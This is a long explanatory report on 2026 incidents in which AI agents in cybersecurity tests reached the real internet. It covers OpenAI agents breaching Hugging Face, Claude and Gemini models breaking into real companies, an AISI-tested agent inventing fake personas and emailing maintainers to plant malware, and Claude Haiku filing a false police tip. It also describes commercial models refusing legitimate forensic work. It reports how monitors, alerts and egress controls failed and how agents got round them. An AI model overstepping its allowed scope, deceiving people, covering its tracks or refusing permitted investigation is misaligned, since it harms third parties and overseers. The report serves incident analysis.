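Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the compromise by connecting several signals.

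noze reports that, according to the later technical timeline, several layers of monitoring produced alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not receive a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. This is compatible with the earlier account if the system connected the alerts only after the agents had spread widely.

The last recorded action came on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. That was about 46 hours after the first command on a worker and more than 57 hours after a worker first leaked production credentials. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend cover had been a weakness.

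The first leak came eleven and a half hours before any agent ran a command on a worker, so Hugging Face had a chance to respond earlier. If it had noticed the leak and revoked the credentials, agents could no longer have used them. The template-injection flaw would still have been open, but responders would have had a reason to examine the workers before an agent found the flaw.

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws in dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which containers could run in its clusters, reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

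Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after the last recorded action. At the time, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents or who was running the system.

### Commercial models and the forensic work

Hugging Face had too many logged events to examine by hand, so it first used commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

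Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so Hugging Face could analyse the logs without sending the attacker's data or its own stolen credentials to another company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

This work also affected how well Hugging Face could contain the breach, because it identified many more of the credentials that the agents had taken. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding it, according to noze.

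Hugging Face complained that the attacker was bound by no usage policy while safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own investigators. The claim about the attacker was nearly true, since OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, but did not conclude that commercial models should have weaker safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center adds that, before an incident, security teams should use real malicious files to test any commercial model they plan to rely on.

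### OpenAI as a worried customer

OpenAI first responded to the breach as a Hugging Face customer. On 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, it asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The attack had ended four days earlier, and OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests.

There had been signs inside the company's systems before the alert on 19 July. On the morning of 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code on Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign access tokens. They used the key to give themselves administrator rights. This was the second such takeover in less than three weeks, and responders discovered it only after the alert.

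OpenAI discovered the breach because its agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. It says those attacks triggered the alert that began its response, but were not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. By the time of the alert, eleven and a half days had passed since the agents regained internet access.

### 19 July by the clock

The theft of 13 July made it easier for agents to regain administrator access on 19 July. These agents, running a different unreleased model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used the key, which still worked. Separately that day, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take control of the machine it ran on.

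| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the machine that hosts Artifactory | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged container in the cluster | 4 h 32 min |
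| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents capture a flag in the test | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

The monitoring tool raised its alert more than two and a half hours before agents read the secrets, and almost four hours before they controlled the host machine. The delay was therefore in responding to the alert. Responders had to trace the activity to ExploitGym before they knew which runs to stop, because an alert about unusual requests does not identify who is making them. They may also have lacked a quick way to stop those runs. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt all evaluation runs of a given type across the company.

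OpenAI also expects staff who are paged about suspicious agent behaviour to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is part of the company's chain-of-thought monitoring, which did not produce the alert on 19 July. If the rule had applied to that alert and staff had been paged immediately, it would have required a pause at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

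The 956 secrets included master keys for the Artifactory package server and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI kept both in the same store, so a single theft put the server and its monitoring at risk. OpenAI does not report that agents used the sensor credentials, and the harm agents could have done with them depends on what the credentials permitted. At worst, agents might have interfered with the system that had detected them.

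Stolen credentials also let agents alter the network boundary by creating public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to internal machines. These potentially exposed part of the research environment to the internet. An egress rule offers little protection if an agent can obtain credentials that let it create new connections.

### The link on 20 July

Responders analysed a file from an earlier test run and traced it to the Organization 1 account, which agents had been using for storage. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

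Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. Willison calls this exchange his favourite detail in OpenAI's Black Hat talk, because a routine request to revoke credentials revealed that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. OpenAI told the public the next day.

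The companies might have made the connection three days sooner. They were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking only about its own data and did not yet know that its systems held evidence of the attack. Comparing technical details could have revealed the connection then if Hugging Face had already found the server's address in its logs. OpenAI's account does not make clear when Hugging Face found it.

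OpenAI began stopping runs the same day it was alerted, but it had no effective warning while its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face had several warnings but did not connect them in time. Better handling of alerts would probably have shortened the intrusion at Hugging Face. It could also have helped OpenAI on 19 July, but OpenAI would have needed wider monitoring to catch the earlier attack.

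### Containment, 20 to 23 July

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six containers that agents had created in the cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

These measures went much further than the repair of 6 July. OpenAI first blocked all outbound connections from its research workloads, then removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine.

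By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of internal research models behind most of the attack, and had locked away the models' weights. On 29 July, they found another saved version of the model that they had missed, still in use with little traffic, and shut it down.

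## Anthropic and Google tests that were wrongly connected to the internet

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is Anthropic's first account of them.

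Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so its models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to exploit a software flaw to get out. Anthropic had told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three other organisations' systems in May, during tests with the same fault. The tests at both laboratories involved the same outside company, Irregular.

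### How Irregular and Anthropic divided the work

Irregular is a small Israeli company that tests unreleased AI models for their developers. It had about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It supplied Anthropic with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional companies. Anthropic wrote the prompt, ran the exercises as part of its regular pre-release testing, and kept the transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did at each step.

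Each company thus controlled part of the test, and neither checked that the whole test was cut off from the internet. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between them. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, used the same word at a conference in London. He said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure.

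Neither company has explained what each side believed. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. If so, someone had to remember to isolate an environment that was normally open, which would help explain the mistake.

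Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its environments. Bloomberg notes that the 11,000-word post doesn't explain the technical fault. Critics in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that it also omits the total number of incidents.

Anthropic's accounts show that its models reached the internet by different routes. In one exercise, the model's container had a direct connection. In another, the model gained access with credentials it found inside the exercise, and in a third it could reach the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. Irregular says that the incidents at its customers had a single cause, and one missing restriction on outbound traffic could explain all three routes. But a test that checked only whether the model's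 container could reach an outside address would probably have missed the second and third.

Anthropic says that it and Irregular could both have checked every path to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran, and read more of the transcripts or network logs. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to catch the problem, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of activity.

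A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) went further and acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security drive had begun in April and involved about 150 product engineers, but Anthropic says the drive missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments.

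### A real company with the fictional target's name

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7's task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was open to the internet.

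The model noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real but continued. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It stopped only when the application no longer responded.

Anthropic found four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked this company. The model eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

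OpenAI reported a similar case in one of Irregular's tests, in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain and a model exploited the real website (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Gemini tests had the same problem, so misleading names affected at least three of Irregular's customers. It isn't public whether they all used the same scenario.

The choice of name was a separate mistake from the open connection, and it was easy to avoid. Whoever set up the test could have searched for the name first or picked an address that nobody can register. The models could still have reached the internet, but they would not have found a real company that looked like their target.

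### A malicious package on a public index

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read a document inside its exercise with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software is installed. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether this was the intended solution, but considers it plausible. The attack would have harmed nobody in a sealed environment with a simulated index.

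The model spent most of the run registering an account on the real PyPI. It needed an email address and looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then convinced itself that this was not the real internet, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them.

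PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The scanner's sandbox was built to handle hostile code, yet that code could reach a working credential, much as it could in Hugging Face's dataset workers.

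Mythos 5 never stopped of its own accord. The session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package.

The Record contrasts an Irregular spokesperson's statement that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action" with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which the model went. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic also says that its models used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities. The model stood out in this run for its persistence, which a test for sophisticated exploits might not measure.

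### A target that had been switched off

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The environment automatically shut down the model's assigned target after 24 hours, while the model was working on it. The model then looked for the missing target and reached the internet.

It then spent a long time testing whether this internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. On that assumption, it scanned about 9,000 hosts and assumed the live ones near its old target were machines for other competitors in the exercise.

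The model broke into one company's application using a common type of database flaw and credentials exposed on a debugging page. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Anthropic wrote in September that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, but a day later corrected the number to one.

Late in the run, the model recognised a real company's name, decided that the system was out of scope and ended its attack. It was the only one of Anthropic's models in these incidents to stop because a target was real, but it had already done the damage. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the reruns.

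### The incident that a review of 141,006 runs missed

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents occurred in six runs, four by Opus 4.7 and one by each of the other models. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often such incidents happen, because the review left out some relevant runs.

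Anthropic had used AI agents to speed up its search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which also investigated the OpenAI incident. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in another of Irregular's exercises.

In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model determined that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort with a command, but an error in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times, and between those attempts it found a way onto the internet and into an unrelated third party's machine.

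The model got administrator access using a password in a file on that machine. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. If the abort command had worked, the run would probably have ended before the model touched anyone else's system.

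Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though the review did not rule out milder ones.

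Anthropic had a transcript of the January run all along, and it was complete enough to show what had happened. Choosing which transcripts to read was harder. The first review covered runs that Anthropic thought could have had internet access, but a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. The second search depended less on that belief because it looked for traces of outside connections in the transcripts.

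Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally automatically reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It hasn't published the size of the sample. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs now known. Sampling is a poor way to find a handful of serious incidents, though it can reveal common behaviour.

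The delay also left open the route that the model in January had used to reach the internet, and the research model used the same route months later. Lahav says that Irregular fixed its problem within a day. If someone had read the January transcript that month, Irregular could have closed the route before the later run began.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations from the July report on 27 July, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows of it. In these cases, almost no one except the developer had records that could have revealed the intrusions, and the developer had not examined them.

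### Gemini's entry into three organisations

Google's incidents became public on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. In May, Irregular had given Gemini capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets that shared names with real companies. Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, but it did, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations.

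Sabin reports that in one case the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and stopped in all three instances. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems.

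Irregular's explanation that the internet connection was open by accident is better supported than TechCentral.ie's claim that Gemini bypassed safeguards and broke out of its sandbox. Irregular told Axios that the same security issues were behind the Gemini incidents and those at other laboratories, and Anthropic's detailed account describes an open path to the internet. Axios also had to correct its story on Anthropic because the models had not escaped.

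There is much less evidence about Gemini's conduct than about Claude's, and it comes mostly from short statements by Google and Irregular and news reports based on them. The reports don't include the number of runs reviewed or a transcript showing what Gemini knew when it stopped. Sabin writes that the model stopped as soon as it realised it had accessed real companies, but by then it had used a guessed password or someone else's credentials to get in.

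Google may well be right that Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, but its account has not faced a public examination comparable to that of Anthropic's. Anthropic also gave a fairly reassuring account of its models in July, then revised it after six weeks of closer study. Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so about seven weeks passed before Google said anything publicly.

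### What the misconfiguration explains

In its July report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. It argued that the models had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise, because they had been told there was no internet. It was also tentatively optimistic because its newest model had stopped.

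On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The company now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning they are willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

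The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion about only 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was testing whether the internet was real.

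This comparison is imperfect because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models relying on a false statement by their developer. Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse on those grounds. It never systematically tested whether its environment was real, and in reruns, stronger evidence that the environment was real changed its statements much more than its actions.

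The false statement explains even less of the two Opus models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack. In its reasoning, the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It mostly treated the machines it found as part of the exercise and never questioned whether it was authorised to enter them.

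None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack or limited where it could look for the flag, and for these models this probably mattered more than the other omission. Anthropic said in July that clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It now recommends that every prompt state the permitted targets and actions, and that boundaries be written as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

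A false claim of this kind also links two safeguards that should be independent. Anthropic's prompt relied on the network being closed. When the network was open, the models lost the outer barrier and had a reason to misjudge what lay beyond it. The belief that the environment was sealed may also help explain why nobody was watching for outside connections. Safeguards that share no server can still fail together if they depend on the same assumption.

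Training may have contributed too. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, which could incline a model to assume it is in one when unsure. Anthropic had also prepared impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete them. It left these out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it was concerned that they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. Three of Anthropic's four incidents began when a model could not reach or defeat its assigned target, as did much of the trouble in OpenAI's research environment.

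Anthropic found no single root cause. It says the models pursued only their assigned task, did not coordinate with one another and did not try to hide what they had done. These findings are limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models, relied heavily on other AI models to classify their answers, and has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth. Anthropic has given METR access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

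All of these incidents required an open connection, and Anthropic believes that none would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. How far each intrusion went depended more on the model, since one model withdrew when it recognised a real company and another deleted a real user's account.

Anthropic has since resumed outside cybersecurity tests under stricter rules. By default, an environment must have no internet connection except to the model itself, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved and monitor runs as they happen. The rules allow exceptions for tests that need the internet. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure what some models can do.

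## Agents that were allowed on the live internet: the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The Anthropic and Google tests reached the internet by mistake. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave agents full internet access for a cybersecurity test, and some of them used it to target real people. Earlier that month, an agent that Anthropic had allowed to browse the web sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

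Both organisations deliberately gave their agents internet access, so they had to rely on restricting what an agent could do online and on someone noticing when it went too far.

### A hacking test with open internet access

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the test compared two cyber ranges, one new and one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

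Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI left the internet connection open to let agents download tools and to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for the second reason.

Downloading tools requires much less access than AISI gave. An allowlist and a rule against sending data would have allowed many downloads and stopped most of what followed, because an agent must send data to open an account or propose a code change. Such a rule would also make the test less realistic, since human attackers have no such limit. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

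Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing. Given that and the missing classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had a recent reason to reconsider the risk. On 21 July, four days before the unauthorised activity at AISI began, OpenAI had publicly linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

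### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent at AISI left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found these and used them. OpenAI's agents had similarly left notes for one another on a shared package server.

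Most of the 19 actions belonged to one effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The effort lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It then sent the project a proposed change containing malicious code.

To get the change approved, the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people, one of whom endorsed the change from a second GitHub account. The agent also emailed both maintainers under false names and sent files through a transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It planned hidden instructions for other people's coding agents.

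A maintainer refused the change, and another person warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

### Effects on people outside the test

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect. In one case, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The damage could have been much worse if they had run it on an everyday computer.

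Several people had to deal with malicious code and false identities without knowing that a government test had produced them. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity broke its terms of service. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Most of that vigilance came from outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI had no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent from doing the same.

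### The alert on 28 July

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of the testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team spotted them through general security monitoring. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

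The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious proposal on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Staff then reviewed the full set of runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert review.

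Having two teams probably helped. The security team could treat the traffic as suspicious without first deciding whether it was normal for a hacking test, and the evaluation team knew the task well enough to see that the agent had gone outside it. AISI's staff also had clearer evidence than OpenAI's staff, who had let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. A malicious proposal to a real public project could not be part of a simulated network.

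The hour covers only AISI's response. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without that traffic, general monitoring might have missed an agent that was opening accounts and sending messages through ordinary websites. The public warning about malware came before the agent's activity ended, so someone outside AISI may have recognised the attack before AISI did.

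### Missing instructions and faulty prompts

AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, according to Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons. One is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Mistakes in the task prompt also led agents in a number of runs to wrongly conclude that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits the problems that blocked tasks caused at OpenAI and Anthropic. But correcting the prompt would have removed only part of the problem, because in some runs agents took unauthorised action even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

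AISI describes the evidence as mixed on how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even so, it called the main Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of how the model's own failures had contributed, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If they behaved better because they knew, good behaviour in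 a test is weak evidence of what a model will do in ordinary work. Either way, AISI maintains that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

### Anthropic's report of 9 October

After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic began looking for unintended actions in other kinds of work, and it published the first results on 9 October. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the cases came from the company's internal use of Claude as well as from tests.

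The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, a news agency story, describes several incidents. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used it to run commands on the server. Other models used access tokens to retrieve information that a site charged for, or bypassed limits in their own web tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step.

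Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it reported in July and September. To its knowledge, none involved customer data or its internal systems.

That assessment seems fair for a form or a paywall. It is less convincing for the university's server, because running commands on someone else's machine without permission is an intrusion even if it has little effect. Claude was using the university's tool for its intended purpose when the error occurred, so a rule about which sites it could visit would not have prevented what it did next.

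### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. At 11:27 that night, the model filled in the site's tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

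Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out sending forms in general. A false report to the police could count as destructive, but the model would have had to make that judgment itself. In the other Haiku case, the model submitted the form despite an explicit instruction not to, so a clearer rule might not have been enough here. A tool that blocked form submissions on live sites would have prevented both submissions.

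The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. As in the AISI case, the safeguard that worked belonged to the recipient. Officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so it is hard to say whether the site would catch another like it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and stopped the automated testing process then, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in all.

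The police did not know about the incident until Anthropic contacted them, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic also notified the other government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

Part of the delay may have occurred because Anthropic was looking for containment failures. In August, it described a new classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It had also searched transcripts of recent evaluations for escapes and badly configured sandboxes. The model that wrote to the police had not escaped, and Anthropic had given it access to the web, so monitoring for containment failures could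 easily miss a harmful action like this one.

### How the two cases were noticed and stopped

| | AISI's hacking test | Anthropic's tip to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Who was watching | A security team, through general monitoring | No live monitoring reported |
| Signal | Data leaving through Tor | None reported at the time; the company found the tip in a later investigation |
| First action to discovery | Up to three days | 72 days |
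| Who stopped the work | AISI staff, who ended all runs | Anthropic, which halted the automated process |
| Discovery to stopping | About an hour | On discovery, according to the police |
| Discovery to telling outsiders | About a week or less for GitHub | Nine days |

Both organisations could stop the work once they knew about it, and they took similar lengths of time to tell the outsiders affected. They differed almost entirely in how long they took to find out. AISI's security team had a signal within days, whereas the tip gave Anthropic no obvious reason to look.

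The two incidents differ too much to conclude that AISI's monitoring was 24 times as fast. Mythos 5 was working on a hacking challenge with its classifiers off, and its main effort lasted more than a day and produced traffic that security software commonly treats as suspicious. Haiku 4.5 was doing everyday tasks and sent one short form to a public website. AISI's general monitoring would probably have missed that form too, because on the network it would have looked like any other visit to an allowed site.

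The two cases also don't show whether the models or the tasks made the greater difference. Neither organisation ran the other's tests, and a fair comparison of their monitoring would need the same models doing the same work under both systems. The cases give some support to having a team outside the test watch for unusual traffic, which is how AISI found an attack its evaluation team had missed. To stop an action like the false tip, a person or an automated check has to examine the agent's submission before it is sent.

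### Restoring access and cutting it off

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run and changed how it designs them, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

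Eight days later, Anthropic suspended live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions, and the updated tools blocked every reported case in the company's tests, according to The Tribune. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools will detect a new kind of mistake.

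Anthropic is also removing or repairing training tasks that reward models for getting round the limits of their tools. It has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, where a model can fill in a form without anyone receiving it. An offline copy of a website is much safer for outsiders, but it may not reproduce the errors and restrictions that led Claude to improvise on live sites.

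## The Drift chatbot breach of August 2025: stolen tokens across many companies

In August 2025, attackers broke into business records at hundreds of companies using credentials stolen from the operator of Drift, an AI chatbot. Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the data theft to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen credentials gave the attackers access to customers' data without any need to trick or control the chatbot, so Drift's model did not cause the breach.

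Companies put the Drift chatbot on their websites to talk to visitors and turn promising conversations into sales leads. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Customers usually connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep sales and support records. The connection stayed open even when no one was using the chatbot.

### How a delegated token works

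Each customer gave Drift a delegated access token, a credential that let it act in Salesforce on the customer's behalf without needing the customer's password. The FBI alert *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) explains that an administrator or another user with enough privileges first approves the outside app. The app then authenticates with tokens issued under the OAuth standard.

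The app normally holds two tokens. With each request it sends an access token, which expires after a limited time. It uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without anyone having to approve the connection again. Someone who steals a refresh token may therefore have access until its owner revokes it.

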